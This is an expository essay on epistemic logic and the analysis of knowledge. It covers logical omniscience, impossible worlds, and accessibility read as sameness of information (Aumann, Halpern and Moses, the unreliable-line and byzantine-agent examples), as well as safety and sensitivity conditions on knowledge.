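The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and colleagues keep the worlds and the accessibility relation, but add a test that the agent must pass. In "Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning" (1988), Ronald Fagin and Halpern assign the agent a set of sentences at each world, called an awareness set. Applied to knowledge, and with X for explicit knowledge, their definition is:

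> Xp is true at w if and only if Kp is true at w and p is in the agent's awareness set at w.

The awareness set can be any set of sentences. If it contains every sentence Nora can form from the concepts she has, the definition explains why she knows nothing about matters that have never occurred to her. But she has all the concepts in "4,871 × 6,293 = 30,653,203" and may be wondering whether it is true. To exclude this sentence, we have to restrict the set to sentences whose truth she has worked out, and the definition doesn't specify which those are. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) is one sign that logicians are still developing logics of awareness.

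In 1994, Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a more specific test called algorithmic knowledge. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and the agent's local state (all the information the agent has at that moment) and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know".

> Xp is true at w if and only if the agent's algorithm answers "yes" to p, given the agent's local state at w.

The algorithm is sound if it answers "yes" only when Kp is true and "no" only when Kp is false. If Nora's algorithm multiplies correctly but stops after ten steps, it answers "yes" to 7 × 8 = 56 and "don't know" to the long product. The eavesdropper's algorithm answers "don't know" to any guess about the message.

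This is probably the best treatment when we already know how an agent computes, as we do with a program. But the worlds play a much smaller role in it. They determine whether the algorithm's answers are correct, while the algorithm determines which consequences of Nora's information she explicitly knows. If she finishes her calculation, she learns something without ruling out any world.

Observation can also take time, memory or energy. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) assign to each piece of evidence the budgets of these resources that are enough to observe it, and develop logics for what an agent can find out within its budget. Nora already has all the evidence she needs, so her difficulty is different.

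### Worlds with hidden contradictions

In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that one of the basic laws of Frege's logic led to a contradiction. Jago (2009), in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, points out that we would naturally say this letter informed Frege of the paradox, although Russell had found it by deduction. If gaining information means ruling out possibilities, the letter must have ruled some out, and they can't have been logically possible ones.

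In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975, reprinted in 1989), Hintikka agreed that logical omniscience is "obviously mistaken". Logical omniscience follows from the truth clause only if every epistemically possible world is logically possible, and Hintikka gave up this assumption. He argues, in a passage that Jago quotes, that people who don't follow up all the consequences of what they know may have to consider "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions".

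The logician Veikko Rantala showed how to construct epistemically possible worlds that are logically impossible. We can treat the sentence "everyone knows someone" as a game in which an attacker draws a person from an urn and a defender then tries to draw someone whom that person knows. The sentence is true if the defender can always win. Each "everyone" or "someone" nested inside another adds another draw. The urn's contents stay the same throughout the game in an ordinary world, but people can go missing from it between draws in Rantala's impossible worlds.

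Suppose Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself. Then it is false that everyone knows someone who knows everyone, because Bob knows only himself and he doesn't know Ann. The attacker wins by drawing Bob first and Ann third. But if Ann is removed from the urn before the third draw, the attacker has to draw Bob again, and the sentence is true. Someone who can think only two draws ahead can't tell this world from an ordinary one. In general, an agent who can think only d draws ahead can't rule out a world just because its urn changes after draw d.

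This construction is ingenious, but it measures the wrong kind of difficulty. Jago points out that the urn makes no difference to sentences without "everyone" or "someone", so every agent still knows all the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"). It doesn't help with Nora's product either, because stating a rule of multiplication takes only a few draws and stating a particular product takes none. A world whose urn stays the same for those few draws agrees with an ordinary world about all these sentences, so if the rules are true there, the product is too, however long the calculation.

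The most permissive option is to let any set of sentences count as a world. Graham Priest calls such worlds "open". At an open world, "it is raining and it is cold" can be true while "it is raining" is not. This avoids logical omniscience, but it no longer guarantees that an agent knows even that it isn't both raining and not raining. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), adds that if any two sentences can differ in truth value at some world, the content of what someone knows is no more than the sentences themselves. Lewis wrote in a letter to Priest that he wanted to reason about subtly impossible situations but not blatantly impossible ones, and admitted that he didn't understand the distinction.

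### Bjerring's argument against a middle way

Jens Christian Bjerring defines a distinction between blatant and subtle inconsistency, then proves that his definition doesn't help. He calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if we can derive a contradiction from it with at most one application of a rule of inference, and subtly inconsistent if it takes more. To model a competent but limited reasoner, we would like to exclude blatantly inconsistent worlds and keep some subtly inconsistent ones.

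Consider these five sentences:

- The fan is running.
- If the fan is running, the power is on.
- If the power is on, the fuse is intact.
- If the fuse is intact, the alarm works.
- The alarm does not work.

Deriving a contradiction takes three applications of modus ponens, the rule that q follows from p and "if p then q". We derive that the power is on, then that the fuse is intact, and then that the alarm works. The five sentences are therefore subtly inconsistent. But a complete world that contains them must also settle whether the power is on and whether the fuse is intact.

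| The power in this world | The fuse in this world | Sentences that yield a contradiction in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Intact or not | The fan is running; if it is running, the power is on; the power is off |
| On | Not intact | The power is on; if it is on, the fuse is intact; the fuse is not intact |
| On | Intact | The fuse is intact; if it is intact, the alarm works; the alarm does not work |

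However the world settles these two questions, it contains a contradiction that takes only one step to find.

The same reasoning works for a chain of any length. If a complete world is inconsistent, some proof starts from sentences in that world and ends with a sentence whose negation is also in it. If every line of the proof is in the world, the world contains a sentence and its negation. Otherwise, the world contains every line before the first missing one, and the missing line follows from these in a single step. Because the world is complete, it also contains the negation of the missing line. So every inconsistent complete world is blatantly inconsistent. Bjerring proves this for propositional logic and expects similar results for stronger logics.

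In Nora's case, a complete world where the rules of multiplication hold but 4,871 × 6,293 is 30,653,204 has to settle every line of the written calculation. At least one line must therefore be wrong given the lines before it, perhaps because somebody carried a digit incorrectly. Nora would reject that line if she looked at it. If we exclude every world with such a mistake, no world with the wrong product is left, and the truth clause again implies that she knows the right one.

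### Incomplete worlds and Jago's reply

The argument depends on the worlds being complete. An incomplete world can contain the five sentences above and leave both the power and the fuse unsettled, so reaching a contradiction still takes three steps. In his 2009 paper, Jago ranked impossible worlds by the number of steps needed to reach a contradiction. Worlds that need many steps are clear epistemic possibilities, explicitly contradictory worlds are clearly not, and some worlds in between are borderline cases.

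Bjerring replies in *Problems in Epistemic Space* (2014) that incomplete worlds lead to a similar dilemma. In the world just described, the fan is running, and the power is on if the fan is running, but it isn't true that the power is on. Nora can infer in one step that the power is on. If this is enough for her to rule the world out, she can also rule out every other world with a one-step gap, and only logically closed worlds survive, by the argument about the first missing line. If it isn't enough, the world may remain accessible, and then she doesn't know that the power is on, although she knows two things from which it obviously follows. Bjerring concludes that we can't use the elimination of worlds to model what ordinary people learn by reasoning.

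In *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, Jago argues that the difficulty arises even if we never mention worlds. Suppose Nora knows the premises of a long proof but not its conclusion. There must be some step where she knows what the step relies on but not what follows from it. But whichever step we pick, we seem to accuse her of failing to know something trivial. Jago compares this to taking sweets at a party, where taking three isn't greedy and taking a thousand is, but nobody can say which sweet makes the difference. Similarly, Nora definitely fails to know some trivial consequence of what she knows, but there is no particular trivial consequence that she definitely fails to know. We therefore can't properly assert that she has missed any particular step, which explains why it seems that she can't miss any.

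Jago builds this into a model with incomplete worlds. If p and "if p then q" are true at an accessible world, q can't be false there, since the contradiction would be too obvious, but it can be neither true nor false. The model has a correct accessibility relation and a family of alternatives to it. If q is not false at any accessible world, one alternative excludes the impossible worlds where q has no truth value, and on that alternative Nora knows q. Something is determinately the case only if it holds on the correct relation and on all the alternatives. So if Nora determinately knows p and "if p then q", it is never determinate that she doesn't know q.

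The vague boundary is an adequate reply to Bjerring only if we also allow incomplete worlds. With complete worlds, every inconsistency takes at most one step to find, and one step is obvious wherever we draw the line. We need the vagueness for the other half of the dilemma, to explain why we never seem to come across anyone who has missed an obvious consequence.

An incomplete world can represent that it is windy and snowing without representing that it is snowing, which Jago accepts is counterintuitive. Allowing incomplete worlds also means that Mp is no longer equivalent to ¬K¬p. The two were equivalent because ¬p was true at every world where p was not. But if neither p nor ¬p is true at one accessible world, and ¬p is true at all the others, Nora doesn't know ¬p, yet p isn't true at any accessible world. We then have to decide whether "p might be so, for all she knows" means that she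 can't rule p out or that p is true at some accessible world.

Other work makes reasoning part of the model. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019), criticise existing impossible-worlds models and distinguish what an agent believes from what the agent can come to believe in a given number of reasoning steps. Mai (2024) develops a similar logic with open worlds. On this approach, Nora need not already know everything she could easily infer. That seems right for a calculation she hasn't started, but the model then depends on facts about how she reasons, much as models of algorithmic knowledge do.

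Some philosophers doubt that impossible worlds are worth adding. Bjerring and Schwarz (2017), in *Granularity problems*, argue that adding them would sacrifice most of what makes possible worlds attractive. Eyinck (2024), in *Should We Embrace Impossible Worlds*, denies that logical omniscience is a conclusive argument for them. Awareness sets and algorithms support this, since they allow for Nora's ignorance without impossible worlds.

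### Impossible worlds in counterfactuals

Outside the analysis of knowledge, philosophers also use impossible worlds for counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, or "if" clauses. Thomas Hobbes mistakenly believed that he had squared the circle, which is impossible. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) compare the claim that we would have been surprised if he had succeeded with the claim that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. Williamson accepts both because he accepts every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent, but the claim about the children seems false.

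That claim can be false if there are impossible worlds where Hobbes succeeds and the children stay sick. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes such worlds as ways things could not have been, and another describes them as worlds where the laws of logic fail. A world where a certain wooden desk is metal may be impossible by the first definition but still obey every law of logic. Huang and Wen separate these cases by dividing worlds into three layers.

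| Layer | Does classical logic hold? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysically possible | Yes | Japan wins the Second World War |
| Logically but not metaphysically possible | Yes | Gold has atomic number 50 |
| Anti-logical | Not necessarily | It is raining and it is not raining |

In the anti-logical layer, the model assigns a truth value to each sentence separately, so "p and q" can be true where p is not. A function f selects, for each world w and antecedent A, a set of worlds where A is true:

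> A > B is true at w if and only if B is true at every world in f(w, A).

If A is metaphysically possible, f selects only metaphysically possible worlds. If A is logically possible, f selects only worlds that obey classical logic. It can select anti-logical worlds only when A is logically impossible. Huang and Wen's example is "If gold had atomic number 50, gold would still be a metal". Element 50 is tin, which is a metal. The antecedent is logically possible, so the selected worlds obey classical logic and we can reason normally about what else would be true in them. A theory that sent every impossible antecedent to worlds without logic would not allow this. But the logic doesn't determine which facts of chemistry to hold fixed.

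This affects Williamson's definition of metaphysical necessity, on which A is necessary if and only if ¬A > ⊥. In the stronger of Huang and Wen's two systems, f always selects at least one world. The worlds it selects on the supposition that gold does not have atomic number 79 obey classical logic, so no contradiction is true in them. The definition therefore fails for a standard example of a metaphysical necessity. Williamson would reject this result, because he holds fixed what gold is made of. The disagreement is about what a supposition lets us vary, which Huang and Wen stipulate in their formal system.

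An impossible world is relevant to what an agent knows only if the agent can't rule it out, but a counterfactual can be about a world the agent has already ruled out. A chemist who is certain that gold has atomic number 79 can still ask what would follow if its atomic number were 50, and a logician can ask what would follow from an explicit contradiction. Conversely, an eighteenth-century mathematician could wonder whether Fermat's last theorem was false without asking what would have happened if it had been.

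For this reason, the three layers don't give us a ready-made accessibility relation for K. If we let R link Nora to worlds in the middle layer, we can represent her not knowing gold's atomic number, as Soames does with his additional world-states. But those worlds obey classical logic, so the long product comes out right wherever the rules of multiplication hold, and she still counts as knowing it. If we also link her to every anti-logical world, she no longer knows even that if it is raining, it is raining. To represent a person who can multiply 7 by 8 but needs a pencil for larger numbers, we would have to link her to only some anti-logical worlds, and the layers provide no way of selecting them.

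## Accessibility as sameness of information

Computer scientists and economists usually set aside limits on reasoning and ask only what an agent's information leaves open. This gives them a simple rule for accessibility. An agent's local state is all the information it holds at a moment, and the rule is:

> wRv if and only if the agent has the same local state in w and v.

The truth clause then implies that an agent knows p when p is true in every world where the agent has the local state it has now.

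*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the rule with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each, and the third stays face down. A player's local state is the card in their hand, and each player has their own accessibility relation. Suppose the first player holds A and the second holds B. The first player can't rule out that the second holds C. If the second player did hold C, they couldn't rule out that the first holds B. So the model must include a world where the first player holds B and the second holds C, even though both players know this is not the actual deal. Without that world, we couldn't work out what the first player knows about the second player's knowledge.

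### Why the logic is S5

Sameness is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so R is too:

- Reflexive: the agent's local state in w is the same as itself, so wRw.
- Symmetric: if the local state in w is the same as in v, then the local state in v is the same as in w.
- Transitive: if w and v share a local state, and v and u share a local state, then w and u share a local state.

A relation with these three properties is an equivalence relation, and the logic of equivalence relations is S5. Agents therefore know what they know and also what they don't know. The second of these is the more surprising, but there is a short direct proof:

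1. Suppose Kp is false at w. Then p is false at some world v where the agent has the same local state as in w.
2. Let u be any world accessible from w. The agent's local state in u is the same as in w, and therefore the same as in v.
3. So v is accessible from u, and Kp is false at u.
4. Since u could be any world accessible from w, K¬Kp is true at w.

The proof works because what the agent knows depends only on its information, which is its local state. The agent therefore knows the same things in any two worlds where it has the same local state.

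Conversely, every equivalence relation fits the rule, since we can treat each equivalence class of worlds as a local state. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, S5 doesn't determine whether we should interpret an equivalence relation in terms of what an agent can tell apart, so someone can accept S5 without thinking of accessibility in this way.

### Partitions and processors

Economists got the idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann. His *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gives each person an "information partition", which divides the possible states of the world into cells that don't overlap. The person learns only which cell contains the true state. An event is a set of states, and someone knows an event when it includes every state in their cell. This is Hintikka's truth clause with an equivalence relation, although Aumann does not cite Hintikka.

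An event is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities and then receive different information, their new probabilities for an event must be equal whenever those new probabilities are common knowledge.

The theorem fails if the two people merely know each other's probabilities, as one of Aumann's examples shows. There are four equally likely states, a, b, c and d, and the true state is a. The first person's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, and the second person's are {a, b, c} and {d}. They consider the event {a, d}.

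- The first person knows that the state is a or b, and so gives the event a probability of 1/2.
- The second person knows that it is a, b or c, and gives the event a probability of 1/3.
- The first person knows the second person's probability, because it is 1/3 in both a and b.
- The second person knows the first person's probability, because it is 1/2 in every state.

So they disagree, and each knows the other's probability for the event. But the second person can't rule out c, and in c the first person couldn't rule out d, where the second person would be certain of the event. The second person therefore doesn't know that the first person knows the second person's probability, so the probabilities are not common knowledge.

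In 1984, two computer science papers applied the concepts of knowledge and common knowledge to systems of several agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the reading of accessibility as indistinguishability to one of them, Daniel Lehmann's *Knowledge, common knowledge and related puzzles*. The other was by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses. In the expanded version, *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), they write that Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein had independently suggested particular versions of the approach to them. Halpern and Moses's book with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, collects much of the work that followed.

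Fagin and colleagues are willing to attribute knowledge even to the wires in a computer, without implying that a machine thinks. According to Halpern and Moses, a processor can have such knowledge without being aware of it and without computing anything. The knowledge is implicit, and a processor that has it is logically omniscient.

### Runs, points and local states

To apply the rule to machines that exchange messages, we need worlds that change over time. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, summarize the standard definitions:

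- A global state consists of every agent's local state, together with the state of the environment, which covers anything else that matters, such as messages in transit.
- A run is a complete history of one possible execution. It assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- A point is a run together with a time.
- A system is a set of runs.

Points serve as the possible worlds. An agent knows p at a point if p is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state. These points can be at different times, so an agent without a clock may not know what time it is.

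A protocol is a rule that determines an agent's action from its local state. The action can't depend on anything else, because an agent can only act on information it has.

### Sending one bit over an unreliable line

A sender has one bit, 0 or 1, to pass to a receiver. In each round the line may lose any message, in either direction, but it never alters one. The sender transmits the bit in every round until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements in the round after it gets the bit, and never stops. The sender's local state consists of the time, its bit, and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver's local state consists of the time and the bit, if the bit has arrived.

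Kₛ stands for what the sender knows, Kᵣ for what the receiver knows, and b for "the bit is 0". In one run, the bit is 0, and the line loses the first message, delivers the second, and then delivers the first acknowledgement.

At time 1, after sending the message, the sender knows that the bit is 0. The sender's local state would be the same if the message had arrived, so it doesn't know whether the receiver has the bit. The receiver has received nothing, and would also have received nothing if the bit were 1 and the line had lost the message, so it doesn't know the bit's value.

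At time 2, after receipt, the receiver's local state contains a 0. The sender transmits only its own bit and the line can't alter it, so the bit is 0 at every point where the receiver has this local state. Kᵣb is therefore true. But the sender's local state still doesn't determine whether the bit arrived, so KₛKᵣb is false.

After the acknowledgement (time 3), KₛKᵣb is true, because the receiver acknowledges the bit only if it has received it. The receiver can't tell whether its acknowledgement arrived, so KᵣKₛKᵣb is false.

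We can check the last claim by comparing four runs at time 3. Run A is the one just described.

| Run | What the line has done | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivered the bit and the acknowledgement | Bit 0, acknowledgement | Received 0 |
| B | Delivered the bit, lost the acknowledgement | Bit 0, no acknowledgement | Received 0 |
| C | Lost everything | Bit 0, no acknowledgement | Nothing received |
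| D | Lost everything | Bit 1, no acknowledgement | Nothing received |

The receiver can't tell C from D, and b is false in D, so Kᵣb is false in C. The sender can't tell B from C, so KₛKᵣb is false in B. The receiver can't tell A from B, so KᵣKₛKᵣb is false in A.

The sender stops transmitting once it has an acknowledgement, but the receiver learns nothing from the silence, even if its local state records every incoming message. This is because the sender may still be transmitting while the line loses every message.

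For KᵣKₛKᵣb to become true, the sender would have to confirm that it got the acknowledgement, and this confirmation would have to arrive. But the sender's local state would be the same if the line had lost the confirmation, so KₛKᵣKₛKᵣb would be false. The same thing happens with every further message, because whoever sends the last one can't tell whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses conclude that each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge.

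Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite exchange over such a line can produce it. Their 1990 paper proves more generally that if communication is not guaranteed, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge had no message arrived. The proof removes the messages from a run one at a time, starting with the last. At each step, at least one agent's history stays the same, which is enough to leave common knowledge unchanged.

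They use the theorem to explain a well-known puzzle about two generals who can win only by attacking together. The generals communicate through a messenger whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. If they attacked under a protocol that guaranteed a joint attack, the attack would be common knowledge between them. But they have no plan to attack if no message gets through, so they can never have this common knowledge, and they never attack, even on a night when the messenger gets through every time.

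### Choosing the runs and choosing the local states

The modeller made two separate choices in this example. One was what to include in the local states, which determines which points an agent can't tell apart. Halpern and Moses discuss several options. If a local state includes everything that has happened to the agent, the agent never forgets. If it includes only the current contents of memory, the agent may forget. At the extreme, an agent has the same local state at every point and still "knows" whatever is true throughout the system. Halpern and Moses recommend different options for different purposes.

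The other choice was which runs to include. Suppose we keep the local states but replace the line with one that delivers every message in the round it is sent. Runs B, C and D can no longer happen, so at time 1 the sender knows that the receiver has the bit, although no acknowledgement has arrived. The sender had the same local state at time 1 on the old line but didn't know this. So a local state determines what an agent knows only in combination with a set of runs.

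Which runs can happen depends on the protocol and on how the line works, not on anyone's information. In run A, the line might have lost the second message as well, which is a restricted kind of counterfactual possibility. An agent's epistemic possibilities are the points of possible runs where it has its present local state. One set of worlds therefore serves for both kinds of possibility, as in the original model of Nora's fan and lamp, and agents again know everything that is true in all the runs, including which protocol they are following.

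This causes trouble when we want a program to depend on what would happen otherwise. Suppose every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive. The sender then needs to transmit the bit only once, and it seems enough to give it this instruction:

> If you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing. Otherwise send it.

Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can carry this out. If the sender is about to transmit, it knows from its own protocol that the bit will arrive, so the instruction requires it to do nothing. If it is never going to transmit, the bit will never arrive, so the instruction requires it to send. They mention that a draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* contained this program and that they did not notice the problem for several months.

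The instruction should have been to do nothing if the sender knows that the bit would arrive *even if it sent nothing now*. To evaluate this condition, we need runs in which the sender departs from its protocol. But once we add them to the system, the agents no longer know which protocol they are following, because they have the same local states at some of the added points as at the original ones. Halpern and Moses therefore rank the runs, giving rank 0 to those that follow the protocol and a higher rank to all others. An agent believes p if p is true at the lowest-ranked points where the agent has its present local state. As long as everyone follows the protocol, these beliefs are true and match what the agents knew in the original system.

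### Adding a faulty run

Adding a single run can also remove knowledge of the bit. Let F be a run in which the bit is 1 and the line loses every message, but at time 2 a memory fault makes the receiver record a 0. From then on, the receiver has the same local state in F as in A. Since the bit is 1 in F, Kᵣb is now false in A, although the events in A are unchanged. KₛKᵣb is false there too. The sender still knows that the receiver's memory contains a 0, but this no longer means that the receiver knows the bit is 0.

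Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, reports a general result of this kind for systems with "byzantine" agents, which can break their protocols in any way and have false memories. For every agent at every point, there is another point where the agent has the same local state but none of the events it recorded took place. So no agent in such a system can know that any event has happened, even in a run where every agent works correctly. This is a formal version of the philosophers' brain in a vat, whose experiences are all artificial. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) stresses that the mere possibility of faulty agents is enough to prevent this knowledge.

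*The Persistence of False Memory* (2020) proves that such runs remain possible even if the agents have perfect clocks and work in synchronized rounds, although these conditions help them detect some faults. According to *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), an agent without synchronized timing can't learn that it is working correctly.

Engineers nevertheless build systems that tolerate such faults, so these agents must be acting on something weaker than knowledge. Kuznets uses a definition of belief that goes back to Moses:

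> Bp is true if and only if K(the agent is correct → p) is true.

In run A, the receiver believes that the bit is 0, because the bit is 0 at every point where the receiver has this local state and is working correctly. It believes the same thing in F, where the belief is false. But a correct agent's beliefs of this kind are always true, so it can safely act on them. A faulty agent may act on false beliefs, but it might have broken its protocol anyway.

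Agents can also learn from senders that may be lying, if there is a limit on how many are faulty. If at most two are faulty and three different senders report the same thing, at least one of the three is correct. A receiver that may itself be faulty again gains belief and not knowledge, since it can't be sure that it received the three messages.

### The arguments against symmetry

Most philosophers reject S5 as a logic of knowledge. Schwarz gives two arguments against symmetry. The first assumes that we know we have hands. A brain in a vat with the same experiences as ours knows very little, and can't rule out being in our situation. Our world is therefore accessible from the vat world. But the vat world isn't accessible from ours, because if it were, we wouldn't know that we have hands.

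The second argument is about someone who is misled into thinking that they know something false. Nora is in this position in w5, where the fan is off and she hears a recording of it from a loudspeaker. She believes that the fan is running (p), and also believes that she knows it. If her beliefs are consistent, she doesn't believe that she doesn't know p, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know p. K¬Kp is therefore false at w5, while ¬Kp is true because p is false. This contradicts principle 5. It also contradicts B, the principle for symmetry. Since ¬p is true at w5, B implies that Nora knows that p might be false, for all she knows, which is equivalent to K¬Kp.

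The second argument is easier to answer. If K stands for implicit knowledge, K¬Kp at w5 means that Nora's local state, together with the facts about which worlds are possible, determines that she lacks the information that p. Someone with a list of the possible worlds and a description of her local state could work this out, but Nora herself need not have any doubts.

However, this answer assumes that Nora has the list. Aumann notes that his model makes a similar assumption by treating the partitions themselves as common knowledge. He argues that this loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets their information. That works when people are unsure what others have been told, since we can add a state for each possibility, but it doesn't help Nora if loudspeakers have never occurred to her.

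In the late 1980s, the economist Dov Samet showed that Aumann's theorem can be extended to agents who may be ignorant of their own ignorance, and whose information therefore doesn't form a partition. The theorem about unreliable communication doesn't need S5 either. Halpern and Moses prove it for any notion of knowledge on which agents know only truths and what an agent knows depends only on its local history.

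But these two conditions are enough to bring back the brain-in-a-vat problem, even without symmetry. If Nora's local state is what she has heard, then it is the same in w5 as in w2, where the fan really is running.

1. Suppose Nora knows p at w2.
2. What she knows depends only on her local state, so she also knows p at w5.
3. But p is false at w5, and nobody knows a falsehood.
4. So Nora doesn't know p at w2.

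This argument doesn't use the truth clause. Anyone who thinks Nora knows in w2 and is fooled in w5 must therefore deny that knowledge depends only on what she has heard.

We could include the source of the sound in her local state, so that hearing a fan and hearing a recording are different states. Then w5 is no longer accessible from w2, and Nora knows p at w2. But by symmetry, neither w2 nor any other world where the fan is running is accessible from w5. This is worse than the original problem, because at w5 she now knows that the fan is off even though the recording is fooling her into thinking that it is on.

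Defenders of the approach usually take the remaining option, which is to leave w5 out of the model. They take K to describe an agent's information relative to the runs the model allows. When Fagin and colleagues describe someone walking in San Francisco on a sunny day who knows that it is sunny there, they add in brackets that they assume the walker doesn't consider it possible that he is hallucinating. They don't believe in one true notion of knowledge, and use S5 because it suits many of their applications. An engineer who wants to know what the receiver's memory establishes when the hardware works has no reason to include run F.

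This is a good defence of the method, but it means accepting that sameness of information is not a complete account of accessibility. Two engineers can agree about everything that happens in run A, including the contents of the receiver's memory, and still disagree about whether the receiver knows the bit, because only one of them allows for run F. If memory faults of that kind can't happen, there is an objective reason to leave F out. But memory does sometimes fail, and people do play recordings. We need a different reason to ignore such cases, for example that they are too remote or too abnormal to matter, and that reason can't come from an agent's local state. Even if we have a good reason to ignore them, the model can't represent both the Nora who knows that the fan is running and the Nora who hears the same sound and is fooled.

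## Accessibility as counterfactual nearness

Nora hears the same sound in w2, where the fan is running, and in w5, where it is off and a loudspeaker is playing a recording. If nobody was at all likely to hide a loudspeaker behind the door, she was in no danger of being fooled in w2. This suggests a test of accessibility that depends on more than her information. A world v is accessible from w if v is near w, meaning that things in w could easily have been as they are in v. On this test w5 isn't accessible from w2, so at w2 Nora can know that the fan is running. But w5 is near itself, so at w5 she doesn't know it.

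This test depends on what could easily have happened, so it brings counterfactual possibilities, or ways things might have been, into the analysis of knowledge. Williamson, in *Modal Epistemology and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, calls such theories "modal epistemology" and traces the tradition back to Dretske in 1970 and Nozick in 1981.

But nearness alone gives wrong answers. Suppose Nora tosses a coin and sees it land heads. It could easily have landed tails, so in some near world it does, and the truth clause implies that she doesn't know it landed heads. The clause can also count too much as knowledge. If the fan in w5 is broken, it is off in every near world, so the clause implies that Nora knows it is off even though she is convinced it is running. To avoid both results, we have to consider what she believes in the near worlds as well as what is true there.

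### Sensitivity and safety

Bp means that the agent believes p. The counterfactual A > B is true when B holds in the closest worlds where A holds. Nozick thought that a true belief is knowledge if and only if it meets two conditions, which philosophers now call sensitivity and adherence. Ernest Sosa argued in 1999 that knowledge requires safety instead.

> Sensitivity: ¬p > ¬Bp. If p were false, the agent would not believe p.

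> Adherence: p > Bp. If p were true, the agent would believe p.

> Safety: Bp > p. The agent would believe p only if p were true.

Safety has the form of sensitivity's contrapositive, but the two aren't equivalent, because a counterfactual and its contrapositive can depend on different worlds. Sensitivity depends on the closest worlds where p is false, however far away they are. For safety, philosophers usually consider all the near worlds and ask whether the agent falsely believes p in any of them. Both conditions give the right answer about the coin, because in the near worlds where it lands tails, Nora sees tails and doesn't believe that it landed heads.

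Safety and sensitivity can give different results in a well-known case that Schwarz uses to motivate safety. Henry is driving through a valley full of fake barns. By chance he stops in front of the only real one and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and seems justified, but most people who consider the case say that he doesn't know. Safety explains this, because he could easily have stopped in front of a fake and made the same judgment. Whether his belief is sensitive depends on what would have stood there if the barn hadn't. If it would have been another fake, his belief is insensitive. If the field would have been empty, he wouldn't have believed there was a barn in it, so his belief is sensitive even though it is unsafe.

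Sensitivity also seems too strict in some cases. In an example from Sosa, someone drops a bag of garbage down a chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. They would have believed this even if the bag had caught on something, so the belief isn't sensitive. But it seems to be knowledge, and it is safe as long as bags don't easily get caught.

Safety also has apparent counterexamples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* repeats one from Neta and Rohrbaugh. A man pours himself some water, drinks it and judges that it is pure. The woman next to him has just won the lottery. If she had lost, as she very nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass. His belief could easily have been false, but Neta and Rohrbaugh say that he knows the water is pure. Anyone who agrees with them and also attributes Henry's ignorance to the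 fakes he nearly stopped at needs to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

### The worlds that each condition checks

Holliday (2014), in *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I*, illustrates the formal difference between sensitivity and safety with an example. A medical student correctly concludes that a patient has a common condition, c. Another common condition, d, causes the same visible symptoms, but the student's laboratory tests distinguish the two. An extremely rare disease, x, makes people immune to c but gives the same results as c on those tests. The student knows about the immunity from textbooks but has not tested for x.

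| World | The patient has | Distance from m1 | The student believes that the patient has |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 (actual) | c | None | c, not x |
| m2 | d | Near | d, not x |
| m3 | x | Far | c, not x |
| m4 | c and x | Farthest | c and x |

We can now test three of the student's beliefs for sensitivity:

- "The patient has c" is false at m2, the closest such world, and the student doesn't believe it there. The belief is sensitive.
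- "If the patient has c, the patient doesn't have x" is false only at m4, where the student doesn't believe it. The belief is sensitive.
- "The patient doesn't have x" is false at m3, the closest such world, but the student still believes it there. The belief is insensitive.

No accessibility relation can reproduce these results. Hintikka's clause uses the same accessible worlds for every proposition, which guarantees closure, so a student who knew the first two propositions would also know the third. Sensitivity avoids this because it is tested at a different world for each belief.

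Safety uses the same near worlds for every proposition:

> The agent safely believes p at w if and only if Bp is true at w, and Bp → p is true at every v near w.

The second half is Hintikka's clause with nearness as the accessibility relation. But we apply it to "if the agent believes p, then p" instead of to p itself, which is why the coin is no longer a problem. In the medical example, the near worlds are m1 and m2, and the patient doesn't have x in either. So the student safely believes that the patient doesn't have x. The belief would be safe even if the student had run no tests, since any belief that is true in all the near worlds is safe. Holliday calls this the problem of vacuous knowledge. It is most obvious with necessary truths. If Nora correctly guesses the product of two large numbers, she could not have believed that answer falsely, although she could easily have guessed a different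 one.

The definition also needs to take account of how the agent forms the belief. Suppose Nora sees the coin land heads, but she nearly looked away, in which case she would have asked a friend who always says "heads". In some near worlds the coin lands tails and she believes the friend. That shouldn't prevent her from knowing what she saw. *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) quotes Sosa's version of safety and one from Duncan Pritchard. Pritchard's avoids this problem by counting only near worlds where the agent forms the belief in the same way.

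 Pritchard requires the belief to be true in nearly all of these worlds, if not all. If we require all of them, the repaired definition is:

> wRv if and only if v is near w and the agent believes p in v in the same way as in w.

> Kp is true at w if and only if Bp is true at w, and p is true at every v such that wRv.
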